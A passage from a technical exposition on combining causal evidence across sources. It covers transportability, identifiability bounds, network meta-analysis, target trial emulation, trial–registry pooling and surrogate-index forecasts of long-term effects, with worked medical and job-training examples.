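The same reasoning works for larger graphs. An algorithm first discards the variables that cannot affect the outcome once the treatment is set. It then groups the remaining variables, putting two together if a hidden common cause links them, directly or through a chain of such links. Each group gives one factor of the answer, which is the distribution of the group's variables when an experimenter sets all the others. In the example, diet links blood pressure and health, so they form one group, and the add-on forms another by itself.

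For each factor, the algorithm searches for a source that meets two conditions. Every mechanism in the group must be the same in the source and the target, and the source's data must be enough to determine the factor. North meets both conditions for the add-on, but only the first for blood pressure and health, because confounding makes its records insufficient. South meets both for blood pressure and health, but its guideline rules it out for the add-on.

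Park and Lee (2026), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, state that the effect is transportable if and only if every factor is transportable from some source. Two sources can therefore be enough even if each determines only some of the factors. Correa's 2021 thesis, *A Computational Perspective of Causal Inference and the Data Fusion Problem*, applies the same matching of factors to a wider set of problems, including samples that misrepresent their own population and policies that depend on the patient, such as giving a drug only to people with high blood pressure.

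The procedure fails if any factor has no source. Suppose doctors in North also followed a guideline of their own. Neither region's data would then show how doctors in the target prescribe. The effect would be 7 points if they prescribed like North's doctors and 18 if they prescribed like South's, and more data from either region would not help determine the effect.

Failure is less obvious when every region has recorded every variable. Suppose South had randomized only the add-on, and that the target had full patient records as well. Consider two models, in both of which half the population has careful habits and these people are the ones who take the diuretic:

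- In one model, careful habits keep people healthy and the diuretic does nothing.
- In the other, the diuretic keeps people healthy and habits do nothing else.

Both models fit the graph, since an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. If blood pressure and the add-on have the same distributions in both models and don't affect health, the models also generate the same data. In the records of all three regions and in both arms of South's trial, everyone who takes the diuretic is healthy and nobody else is. But if the agency gave everyone the diuretic, 50% of people would be healthy under the first model and 100% under the second. The effect is therefore not transportable, meaning that the graph and the data don't determine it.

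Whenever the procedure fails, there are two models that share the same graph and agree on the available data but disagree on the effect. Researchers first proved this completeness result for effects in a single population, where the three rules of the do-calculus derive a formula whenever one exists. They later extended it to transport and to the fusion of several sources. An analyst whose algorithm has failed therefore needs different data or stronger assumptions, because no derivation from the same graph and the same kinds of data can succeed.

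The theorems assume only the graph, so an effect that is not identifiable from the graph alone may become identifiable under further assumptions, such as that all effects are linear. Even without them, the data actually collected may leave little doubt about the effect, because non-identifiability means only that some possible data would leave it undetermined. For example, if 99% of patients already take the diuretic, giving it to the remaining 1% can change the share of patients who are healthy by at most one percentage point.

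These theorems also assume that each dataset consists of independent observations of similar units, which is not true of many sources that people want to combine. In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) describe a factory that plans to upgrade one step of a three-step production process. The factory has a continuous record of the old process and separate test results for the new step, some from experiments. Rabel and Runge learn each mechanism from whichever dataset contains repeated instances of it, then assemble the mechanisms into a model of the upgraded process. Their method is complete for ordinary independent observations. They think it is probably also complete for combining populations and experiments, but they leave this and several related claims as conjectures.

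### Bounds when a factor is missing

An effect that isn't identifiable may still be known to lie within a range. Park and Lee call such an effect partially transportable if the sources rule out some of the previously possible values.

Suppose again that nothing is known about how doctors in the target prescribe the add-on. South's full trial still limits how large or small the diuretic's effect can be. Among patients on the diuretic, the worst guideline gives the add-on only to those with normal blood pressure, and 55% end up healthy. The best gives it only to those with high blood pressure, and 72% end up healthy. Without the diuretic, the corresponding figures are 37% and 66%. The effect therefore lies between −11 and +35 points. This range is too wide to show that the policy would help, but it rules out an effect of 50 points.

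A different argument applies when the missing factor involves confounding. Patients who already take the diuretic would have the same outcome if the agency made everyone take it. Nothing is known about how the others would respond. This gives the natural bounds, which date from work by Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

In the example with careful habits, half of all people take the diuretic and are healthy, and the other half don't take it. The bounds are therefore 50% and 100%. The two models give exactly these values, so no analysis of the same data could narrow the range.

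With a single set of records, these bounds can never show that one treatment is better than another. The upper bound for a treatment is at least the share of people who did not receive it. The lower bound for any other treatment is at most the share who received that other treatment, and these people are all among those who did not receive the first. The ranges therefore always overlap or touch. Separating them requires data from another source, such as a trial of one of the treatments.

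Park and Lee apply the natural bounds to individual factors and combine these bounds with the factors that other sources determine exactly. They aim to help a learning system that tries out actions in a new environment. The system can skip an action whose best possible result is worse than a result that another action is sure to achieve.

Park and Lee guarantee that the bounds are valid, but the bounds are not always as narrow as possible. In their worked example, where the data come from a trial of C alone, the upper bound adds the share of people who did not receive treatment A once for each possible value of B. With two levels of blood pressure and 90% of patients on the diuretic, the interval would be 20 points wide (unless the cap at 100% shortened it), although 10 points would be enough. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee corrected the conditions for one of the bounds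 in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, as well as an experiment that had not established the claimed benefit.

Assuming a limit on how much the missing mechanism could differ from a known one also narrows the range. If doctors in the target prescribe the add-on at rates within 10 percentage points of North's in every row of the table, the diuretic's effect lies between about 3 and 12 points. The agency could then conclude that the policy helps.

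Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to whole models in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*. They look for a single map that turns the source model into the target model and gives the right result for every intervention of interest. If an exact map exists, the effects of all these interventions transport at once. This is a stronger requirement than having a formula for each effect, because each effect may be transportable even when no single map produces them all.

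If there is no exact map, the method uses an approximate one and calculates a range for each effect from that map's largest possible error. The range covers every target whose mechanisms and background conditions lie within a chosen distance of the source's, so it can be calculated even if there are no data from the target or no formula for the effect exists. The method's practical algorithm is for linear models with additive noise.

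In tests on simulated data and one real ecological dataset, the ranges contained the true effect when the chosen distance was at least as large as the actual difference between source and target. These results support the mathematics, but an agency with no data from the target has to judge the distance for itself. Specifying the direction and size of the expected change as well made the ranges several times narrower. This can help if, for instance, the agency knows that its doctors prescribe more cautiously than North's, but it adds another assumption that could be wrong.

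### Sources with different levels of detail

The diuretic example assumed that both regions recorded the same variables. In practice, one might record only whether blood pressure was high, while the other records the exact reading. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* extends it to several detailed models that each describe a different part of one coarse model.

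Its main example is a forest. One study covers deer, squirrels, berry bushes and hunting by humans. Another counts wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. To combine them, an ecologist can add the counts of the two kinds of deer and treat wolves and eagles as a single variable, predators. The variables in the coarse model are then humans, predators, deer and squirrels.

The coarse model produced by adding up the counts must also predict the effects of interventions correctly. The test compares two calculations. One intervenes in the detailed model and then adds up the results, while the other adds up first and then intervenes in the coarse model. The paper calls the map from the detailed model to the coarse one consistent if both calculations always give the same answer, and otherwise measures its error by the largest difference between them.

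Suppose that wolves eat only deer and eagles eat only squirrels. Releasing ten more predators then has no definite effect on deer, because ten wolves would reduce the deer population and ten eagles would not. A model with a single variable for predators could not predict both results, even with more data, so the ecologist would have to keep wolves and eagles separate.

Even if every map is consistent, the studies may not determine a single combined model. The forest studies share deer and squirrels, but neither includes both humans and predators. The paper gives an example in which more than one combined model is consistent with all the detailed ones. It conjectures that the combined model is unique if each causal arrow and each confounding link is constrained by at least one study.

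A simulation of the forest tested whether merging improves estimates. The study with hunting supplied 2,000 observations and the one with predators supplied 4,000. The researchers estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels and measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The error was 0.34 using only the hunting study, 0.77 using only the predator study and 0.22 using both.

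This is a single simulated case, and a relatively easy one, since both studies had recorded deer and squirrels in some form. Merging gave the researchers more observations of a relationship that each study could already estimate. They also estimated the joint distribution of predators and humans, which neither study had recorded together. They had to fill in the missing values to do this, so their estimate depends on the assumptions of the method they used.

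### Testing identifiability by simulation

A formula that gives the exact effect with unlimited data may be useless with 100 patients. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, propose a test that accounts for the amount of data. The analyst first specifies a prior, a probability distribution over the causal models the analyst considers plausible. A program draws many models from this prior, generates a dataset from each and calculates each model's true effect. A neural network then learns to predict the effect from the dataset. If its predictions for new models are within a chosen margin of error often enough, the effect counts as computationally identifiable.

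One of their experiments varied the mixture of observational and experimental data. The treatment could take any numerical value, and a hidden confounder affected both the treatment and the outcome. In the experimental data, the treatment was a random number between −1 and 1. The network had to predict what would happen if everyone's treatment rose by one unit from its natural level.

Adding experimental data to observational data made the predictions much more accurate, especially when confounding was strong. But when all the data were experimental, accuracy fell sharply, to below its level with observational data alone. Bynum and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the treatment levels in the experiment and in the target.

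The division into factors makes this less surprising, because the answer depends on both people's natural treatment levels and how they respond to treatment. Randomization replaces the natural levels, so only the observational data show them. The experiment also provides no information about treatments above 1, although someone with a natural level of 0.5 would move to 1.5. For the effect of moving everyone from 0 to 1, the natural levels would not matter, and experimental data alone could be enough.

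The test's outcome also depends heavily on the network. When networks predicted effects on individual people, larger datasets sometimes made the predictions substantially worse. In one setting with 100 observations, one type of network explained 89% of the variation in the true individual effects and another only 47%. A test may therefore fail because the network was unsuitable, even if the data contain the answer.

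A successful test depends on the prior in the same way. Suppose the analyst applied it to the diuretic and careful habits, with a prior that almost always generated models in which the diuretic affects the outcome and careful habits do not. The network would learn to predict a large effect, and it would be right for nearly all the simulated models. The effect would then count as computationally identifiable, although real data could not distinguish it from no effect. The test is more useful for planning a study once the causal assumptions are fairly secure, for example when deciding how to split a budget between running a trial and collecting records.

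## Checking combined estimates against randomized trials

Bynum and colleagues could check their network's predictions because they had simulated the true effects. For real treatments, the closest thing to a known effect is the result of a randomized trial of the same question. Medical researchers have compared two kinds of combined estimate with trial results many times. One kind compares two drugs that were each tested against a third, and the other comes from studies that use insurance records to imitate a trial.

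### Comparing two drugs through a third

Suppose one trial compares drug A with drug B, another compares drug C with drug B, and nobody has tested A against C. A doctor choosing between A and C can still compare them indirectly.

Each trial reports a log odds ratio. The odds of a stroke are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. The log odds ratio is the logarithm of the odds on one drug divided by the odds on the other, and a negative value means fewer strokes on the first drug. Say that A against B gives −0.50, with a standard error of 0.15, and C against B gives −0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. Subtracting one from the other removes B:

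A against C = −0.50 − (−0.20) = −0.30.

The errors of the two trials are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.19. The best guess is that the odds of a stroke are 26% lower on A than on C, but the data are compatible with anything from 55% lower to 21% higher.

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, note that a direct comparison is four times as precise as an indirect comparison with the same number of patients. Dividing the patients between two trials doubles the variance of each result, and subtracting one result from the other doubles it again. Network meta-analysis recovers some precision by combining all the direct and indirect evidence on a set of treatments.

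The subtraction preserves the randomization within each trial, whereas directly comparing the stroke rate on A in one trial with the rate on C in the other would lose it. But nobody randomized patients between the trials, so the method needs a further assumption, transitivity. Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, define it as a similar distribution of effect modifiers across the comparisons. An effect modifier is anything that changes the size of a treatment's effect, such as how ill the patients are.

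A difference in severity can produce the numbers above even if A and C are equally good. Suppose each drug has a log odds ratio against B of −0.20 in mild cases and −0.80 in severe ones. The trial of A enrolled equal numbers of mild and severe cases, while the trial of C enrolled only mild ones. If each trial reports the average over its patients, the results are −0.50 and −0.20, and the indirect comparison favours A by 0.30. Larger trials would only narrow the interval around this wrong answer. If the trial of A also reported its results by severity, the analyst could correct the error by using only its result for mild cases.

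Real trials also differ in whom they enroll. Ung, Hernán and Dahabreh (2026), in *Using the target trial framework for combining information*, consider how to compare dabigatran with edoxaban, two drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. No trial has compared them directly, but the RE-LY trial compared dabigatran with warfarin, an older drug, and ENGAGE compared edoxaban with warfarin. ENGAGE enrolled only people who scored at least 2 on a scale of stroke risk, whereas RE-LY also enrolled people who scored 0 or 1. An analyst can drop these low-risk patients from RE-LY, but the comparison then applies only to people at higher risk.

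Matching the patients may still not be enough, because taking part in a trial can change outcomes through extra monitoring or counselling. In *Comparing randomized trials*, Chiu and Dahabreh (2026) work out when two trials should agree despite such effects. If frequent check-ups improve health equally in both arms of a trial, they don't change the difference between the arms. If the check-ups mainly help people on the new drug, for example by catching its side effects early, a second trial with fewer check-ups could give a different result even with identical patients.

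### A cycle of results from one population

In a single population, the log odds ratios for A versus B and B versus C must sum exactly to the one for A versus C, because each is a difference between two of the same three log odds. Studies of the same people can still contradict each other if each study omits some of the possible outcomes. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (Mazaheri, Jain and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an invented dataset.

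Suppose everyone in a population of 18 develops one of three diseases, P, Q or R. The table gives their counts, with age groups and diseases added here for illustration.

| Age group | Treatment | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle-aged | Yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Old | Yes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Young | No | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle-aged | No | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Old | No | 1 | 2 | 0 |

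A clinic that sees only patients with P or Q wants to know whether the treatment makes P more likely. It compares treated and untreated patients within each age group, then averages over the three equally sized groups. Among the treated, the share with P is 2/3 in the young, 0 in the middle-aged and 1 in the old, for an average of 5/9. Among the untreated, the shares are 0, 1 and 1/3, for an average of 4/9. The clinic concludes that treatment shifts patients from Q towards P by 1/9, or about 11 percentage points. By the same calculation, a clinic for Q and R finds an 11-point shift towards Q, and a clinic for R and P finds an 11-point shift towards R.

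The treatment cannot make all three diseases more common when everyone gets exactly one. In the full table it has no average effect, since each disease affects a third of the treated and a third of the untreated. The clinics calculated correctly and adjusted for the only confounder, but their estimates are wrong because leaving out a disease removes different numbers of treated and untreated people from each age group. The clinic for P and Q sees all three of the treated young people but only one of the three untreated ones.

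Mazaheri and colleagues built the table from a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If three voters rank the options P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, different majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that when every study averages over the same mix of age groups, the studies can produce exactly the same pairwise results as ranked votes can.

The theorem also limits how strong a cycle can be. Within one treatment group, the three shares around a cycle must add up to between 1 and 2. If 90% of the treated patients in one clinic have P rather than Q, and 80% in another have Q rather than R, then at most 30% in the third can have R rather than P. If the third clinic reported 50%, it must have studied different people or made an error. An analyst can therefore detect some contradictions without knowing the full table.

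### How often direct and indirect results disagree

When researchers have compared A with C directly as well as through B, the indirect estimate can be checked against the direct one. Song and colleagues collected 112 such cases from systematic reviews, covering 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients. The direct and indirect results differed significantly in 16 cases, or 14% (95% confidence interval 9% to 22%), whereas about 5% would differ significantly by chance alone. An earlier study had found 3 disagreements in 44 cases.

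Direct and indirect comparisons disagreed more often when there were few trials and when the outcome was a matter of judgement. In the 65 cases where Song and colleagues could identify a newer or more intensive treatment, indirect comparison did not significantly overestimate or underestimate its benefit. The practical consequences of disagreement could still be large. Of 39 direct comparisons that had shown a significant difference between treatments, 14 were no longer significant after the indirect evidence was added.

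Veroniki and colleagues later tested 201 whole networks, each with at least four treatments, and again found significant inconsistency in 14%. The true rate is probably higher, because the test misses many real conflicts. If a share s of the networks is inconsistent, and the test detects half of those and gives a false alarm in 5% of the rest, then 0.5s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.14, so s is 20%. If the test detects 80%, s is 12%. Veroniki and colleagues estimate that the true rate is between these two values. If the test detects only 30%, which is plausible for small networks, s is 36%.

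The example of A and C shows how a test can miss a conflict. Suppose a head-to-head trial enrols the mild cases and correctly finds no difference, with a standard error of 0.20. The direct result is 0 and the indirect one is −0.30, but the standard error of the gap is 0.32, so the gap is not significant. A test would detect a true gap of this size only about 15% of the time. An analyst who combined the two results because the gap was not significant would get −0.12, which is more precise than the direct result but wrong.

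Tests for inconsistency can also miss disagreements in published networks. In a network of gum treatments in *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026), no test for inconsistency was significant, yet for one pair of treatments, the direct evidence favoured one by 0.10 mm and the indirect evidence favoured the other by 0.55 mm. *Comparative effectiveness of exercise and self-management interventions* (2026), which covers digital support for people with knee osteoarthritis, also reported no conflict in its tests on pain. But two of the indirect estimates had standard errors above 63, so almost any direct result would have seemed consistent with them.

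Averaging can also hide a conflict. If one indirect path from A to C gives −0.6 and another gives +0.6, their average matches a direct result of 0. *Path-Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta-Analysis* (2025) therefore compares every path separately. This also works for pairs of drugs that nobody has compared directly, where indirect comparison matters most.

In *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) scored how similar the trials in a comparison were, but the scores did not predict disagreement well enough to show in advance which comparisons to trust. A conflict between direct and indirect results also doesn't show which one is wrong. *A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research* points out that the indirect result may come from better trials.

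### Imitating trials with insurance records

An indirect comparison still uses data from randomized trials, whereas target trial emulation tries to reproduce a trial from existing records, without randomization. Researchers write a protocol for the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments they compare and when follow-up starts. They then follow it as closely as the records allow.

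The best-known test of this approach is RCT-DUPLICATE, which emulated 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The team paired people starting one drug with similar people starting the comparison drug. They matched them on a propensity score, which is a person's estimated probability of receiving a particular drug given their history, based here on more than 100 characteristics. The team registered every protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

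The table shows six of the results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups, and a value below 1 favours the drug under test.

| Trial and condition | Trial result (95% interval) | Records before matching | Records after matching (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER, diabetes | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 0.57 | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) |
| HORIZON-PFT, osteoporosis | 0.59 (0.42–0.83) | 1.08 | 0.72 (0.55–0.94) |
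| PARADIGM-HF, heart failure | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) | 0.95 | 1.02 (0.91–1.14) |
| IMPACT, chronic lung disease | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04–1.23) |
| CAROLINA, diabetes | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | 0.92 | 0.91 (0.79–1.05) |
| PRONOUNCE, prostate cancer | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | 1.70 | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) |

In LEADER, matching removed most of an exaggerated benefit, and in HORIZON-PFT, a benefit appeared only after the raw records were matched. In IMPACT, the records indicated harm but the trial had found a benefit, and neither estimate's interval included 1.

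Across all the pairs, the correlation between the trial results and the emulations was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). This overstates the agreement, because correlation ignores constant errors. If every emulation had overstated the hazard ratio by 30%, the correlation would have been 1. In a quarter of the pairs, the two results differed by more than chance would explain, compared with the 5% expected if both methods were unbiased. The emulated estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval in 66% of pairs. Even the estimate from a second trial of the same size would fall inside it only about 83% of the time.

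Wang and Schneeweiss then divided the pairs by how closely the records had let them copy the trial. The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 closest emulations and 0.53 in the other 16. This difference is suggestive, but the team devised the split when it already knew which emulations had failed, and the confidence interval for the 0.53 runs from 0.00 to 0.83. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a reanalysis of the same project by Heyard and colleagues, traced much of the disagreement between trials and emulations to three features of the trials. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record drugs. Some made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, so the result partly reflected the effect of stopping. In others the drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking it before then.

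A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that close emulation improves agreement with trials. It covered 106 pairs from 49 studies, including most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs that met criteria for close emulation adapted from RCT-DUPLICATE. The overall figure is probably the better guide to what a typical emulation achieves, because the RCT-DUPLICATE team had selected trials that looked feasible to copy.

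On average, the ratios from the emulations in the review were only 3% lower than those from the trials, but the errors went in different directions for different outcomes. The emulated ratios were 24% too low for blood clots in the veins, 9% too low for major heart problems and 20% too high for respiratory outcomes, though the last figure is based on five pairs.

Almost all of these emulations took place after the trial's results were public. Even an honest analyst who knows the answer can keep adjusting the eligibility rules until the emulation matches it, and failed attempts may go unpublished. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE are exceptions, because the RCT-DUPLICATE team registered its protocols and produced its results before either trial reported. Both predictions agreed with the trials. CAROLINA was a fair test, but PRONOUNCE's interval was so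 wide that a 40% reduction in risk and a doubling would both have counted as agreement.

### Letting a test decide whether to pool

When a trial is too small, researchers may want to supplement it with records rather than replace it. They can then check the records against the trial before the records influence the result.

Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2026), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, describe such an analysis of CALGB 9633, a trial that randomized 344 people with early lung cancer to chemotherapy after surgery or to observation alone. The trial was too small to show how the benefit varied with tumour size, so the analysts considered combining 319 of its patients with 15,166 similar patients from the National Cancer Database, an American registry. Because treatment in the trial was randomized, they could use the trial to test whether the registry implied a compatible effect. The test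 did not reject compatibility, so they pooled the two datasets. Had it done so, they would have left the registry out.

In the trial data alone, chemotherapy lowered the estimated risk of dying within three years by 9.4 percentage points for a tumour of 4.82 cm, with an interval from a 20.2-point reduction to a 1.5-point increase. After pooling with the registry data, the estimated reduction was 7.6 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 11.5. The pooled interval excludes zero, so it indicates a clear benefit that the trial alone could not establish.

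This test had little power to detect bias in the registry. If the pooled result is roughly an average of the two sources weighted by precision, the intervals imply that the registry alone gave a reduction of about 7.3 points and that the gap between the sources has a standard error of about 6 points. An ordinary 5% test would reject the registry only if the gap exceeded roughly 12 points. If chemotherapy did nothing and the registry's entire benefit came from doctors choosing healthier patients for it, the test would still have accepted the registry about three times in four. Such bias is plausible, because when researchers used this registry to replicate 141 cancer trials, the hazard ratios for survival agreed with the trials in only 56% to 70% of the analyses.

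The registry is attractive because the trial is small, but the trial's small size also weakens the test of whether the two agree. The pooled estimate is close to the trial's own, but this is not reassuring, because the pooled data include the trial's patients and the two sources would not have been pooled if their estimates had differed greatly.

The DEVOTE trial compared two insulins in 7,637 people with diabetes. When van der Laan and colleagues pooled the trial with patients from an insurance database, the estimated effect on heart problems at two years was in the opposite direction from the trial's own estimate. They then used a method that uses the trial data to estimate the bias from the outside data and corrects for it. At a year and a half, this method estimated a risk reduction of 0.65 percentage points, close to the trial's 0.70. Its confidence interval was about half as wide as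 the trial's and just excluded zero. At two years, the method's interval included zero.

Yang and colleagues classify both analyses as exploratory because nobody had specified them in advance. They argue that data cannot test an assumption that the analyst chose after seeing those data. They would have accepted the same design as primary evidence if the DEVOTE team had fixed beforehand the method, the time point, and a limit on how much bias the outside data could introduce.

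### Agreement for the wrong reasons

An estimate from observational records can exactly match the result of a large trial and still be biased. In *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) split the gap between the two results into the true difference between the populations and the bias within the records, which can cancel. Suppose a drug helps 5 in 100 of the people in a trial and 8 in 100 of the wider population, but confounding lowers the estimate from the records to 5 in 100. An agency that took the match as proof that the records were unbiased would underestimate the benefit to the wider population.

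Researchers can learn more from a disagreement if they look for its cause. Early analyses of the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected against heart disease and stroke, but the randomized part found an increased risk. Many women in the observational part had started the therapy before they enrolled, and those who suffered harm early on were less likely to join as users. Demirel and colleagues propose a way to distinguish such causes by checking which patients show the largest bias. If the cause is hidden confounding, for example, the bias should be largest among patients whose treatment is hard to predict from their records, because unrecorded factors influence their treatment most.

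A trial also tests only the question it was designed to answer. Wang and colleagues describe a common plan in which researchers first check an emulation against a trial, then apply the same protocol to people whom trials usually exclude, such as pregnant women or patients with several diseases. The check would reveal severe confounding among people like those in the trial. But doctors may withhold a drug from frail patients for reasons that hardly arise in healthier ones, and the trial gives no information about the confounding this causes. Checks that need no trial can detect some of it.

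The problem is most serious when the combined estimate replaces part of the trial itself. Kakularam and colleagues replaced the placebo group of SORAML, a leukaemia trial, with patients generated by an AI model. The hazard ratio was 0.66 with the artificial patients and 0.64 with the real ones. Yang and colleagues still rate this as exploratory, because nobody could have made the comparison in a study that really lacked a placebo group.

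## Predicting long-term effects from short experiments

Many randomized trials end years before the outcome that matters most. A job-training experiment may follow people for 18 months when the government wants to know about the next nine years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine such an experiment with a second dataset that covers the later years. The experiment records the treatment and some early outcomes. The second dataset records the same early outcomes and the late one, but not the treatment. Because no one's record contains both the treatment and the late outcome, the early outcomes must serve as surrogates that link the two.

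### How the forecast works

In a hypothetical training experiment, 50% of trained people have a job after one year, compared with 30% of untrained people. A second dataset follows similar people for nine years. Of those who had a job after one year, 60% have one after nine years, compared with 30% of those who did not. The predicted employment rate after nine years is therefore 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% for trained people and 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39% for untrained people. The predicted long-term effect is 6 percentage points, much smaller than the first-year effect of 20 points, because many people who have a job after one year no longer have one after nine.

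The general formula takes three steps. Let t be the treatment, s the early outcomes, x background characteristics that the treatment cannot change, and Y the late outcome. The superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the experiment and the second dataset. Because the treatment is randomized,

E¹[Y | do(t)] = Σ E¹[Y | t, s, x] P¹(s | t, x) P¹(x), summed over s and x.

The experiment ended too early to supply the first factor. But if the treatment gives no further information about Y for someone whose s and x are known, t drops out and the factor becomes E¹[Y | s, x]. If the early and late outcomes are related in the same way in both datasets, E²[Y | s, x] can replace it:

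E¹[Y | do(t)] = Σ E²[Y | s, x] P¹(s | t, x) P¹(x).

The surrogate index is E²[Y | s, x], the late outcome predicted from a person's early outcomes and background. An analyst fits this prediction in the second dataset, applies it to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average prediction in the treated and untreated groups. With a linear model, this is the same as multiplying the effect on each early outcome by its regression coefficient and adding the results. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the coefficients are $100 of yearly earnings per maths point and $50 per reading point, the forecast is a $500 increase in yearly earnings.

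### Four conditions

In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of". Y(t) and S(t) are the late and early outcomes a person would have under treatment t, and Y(t, s) is the late outcome if an experimenter set the treatment to t and the early outcomes to s.

| Condition | In symbols | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment is randomized | T ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) given X, in the experiment | It holds by design |
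| Treatment affects Y only through S | Y(1, s) = Y(0, s) | Not with these two datasets |
| S and Y have no unmeasured confounder | S ⊥ Y(t, s) given T and X | Not with these two datasets |
| S and Y are related in the same way in both datasets | E¹[Y \| s, x] = E²[Y \| s, x] | Not until the experiment's late outcomes arrive |

Athey and colleagues combine the second and third conditions into one, called surrogacy (T ⊥ Y given S and X). They prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when no dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. But an analyst can still check that the second dataset includes people like those in the experiment, with similar early outcomes. If the experiment runs a little longer, the analyst can also test whether outcomes from the first few months predict the effect over the next few.

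The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that an early job does nothing for later employment, and that the 60% and 30% in the training example differ only because motivated people find work both early and late. The forecast is still 6 points, but the true effect is zero. Surrogacy fails even though the treatment has no path to Y that bypasses the early job. Some trained people have a job after one year only because of the programme, and they are less motivated on average than people who found work without it. Among people with a job after one year, knowing who was trained therefore still helps predict who will have a job after nine years.

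Using several surrogates can make the second condition more plausible. If a misleading advertisement attracts clicks, clicks alone will wrongly predict more purchases, but time spent on the seller's website may reveal the lack of interest. Extra surrogates do not guarantee the fourth condition, which can fail when early success leads to further investment. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that this later investment can raise the late outcome in historical data, and that the index wrongly attributes the increase to the early outcomes. The forecast for a new treatment therefore tends to be too large.

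### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on data from Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial of GAIN began in the late 1980s, and researchers followed the participants for 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the short experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. For the second dataset, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and removed all information about who had been in the programme.

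The outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person worked. In Riverside, the programme raised this share by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The table compares this effect with forecasts from shorter periods. The naive forecast assumes that the average effect so far will continue. The last column tests surrogacy by using the full Riverside data to estimate how much of the effect the early outcomes leave unexplained. Standard errors are in brackets.

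| Quarters used | Naive forecast | Surrogate index | Effect left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 (1.0) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) | 2.4 (0.9) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.8) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 (0.6) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) | −0.5 (0.3) |

Using six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years before it could be measured directly. The naive forecast was almost twice the true effect because the programme's benefit faded. The results for earnings were similar. The true effect was $249 a quarter, compared with $239 from the six-quarter index and $327 from the naive forecast.

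The outcome includes the six quarters used to predict it, which makes the test easier. Removing them gives a rough forecast for the other 30 quarters of (36 × 6.1 − 6 × 11.7) / 30 = 5.0 points, against an actual effect of 5.3, so the overlap does not explain the forecast's accuracy. The forecast and the actual effect also come from the same Riverside participants, so if chance put more employable people in the programme group, both would be too high.

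An analyst in the 1980s would not have known that six quarters were enough. The one-quarter index has a standard error of only 0.3, but its estimate is more than 5 points from the true effect. The standard error is small because the index leaves out the variation in later employment that early outcomes don't predict. The standard error also doesn't account for the possibility that the conditions are false.

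One condition did not hold, because people in Riverside had a nine-year employment rate 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and the same record over the first six quarters. The gap was statistically significant. But a gap that is the same for everyone shifts the forecasts for the treated and untreated groups equally, so it does not change the difference between them. A difference between places in how often an early job leads to lasting work would matter more, and the test did not examine this.

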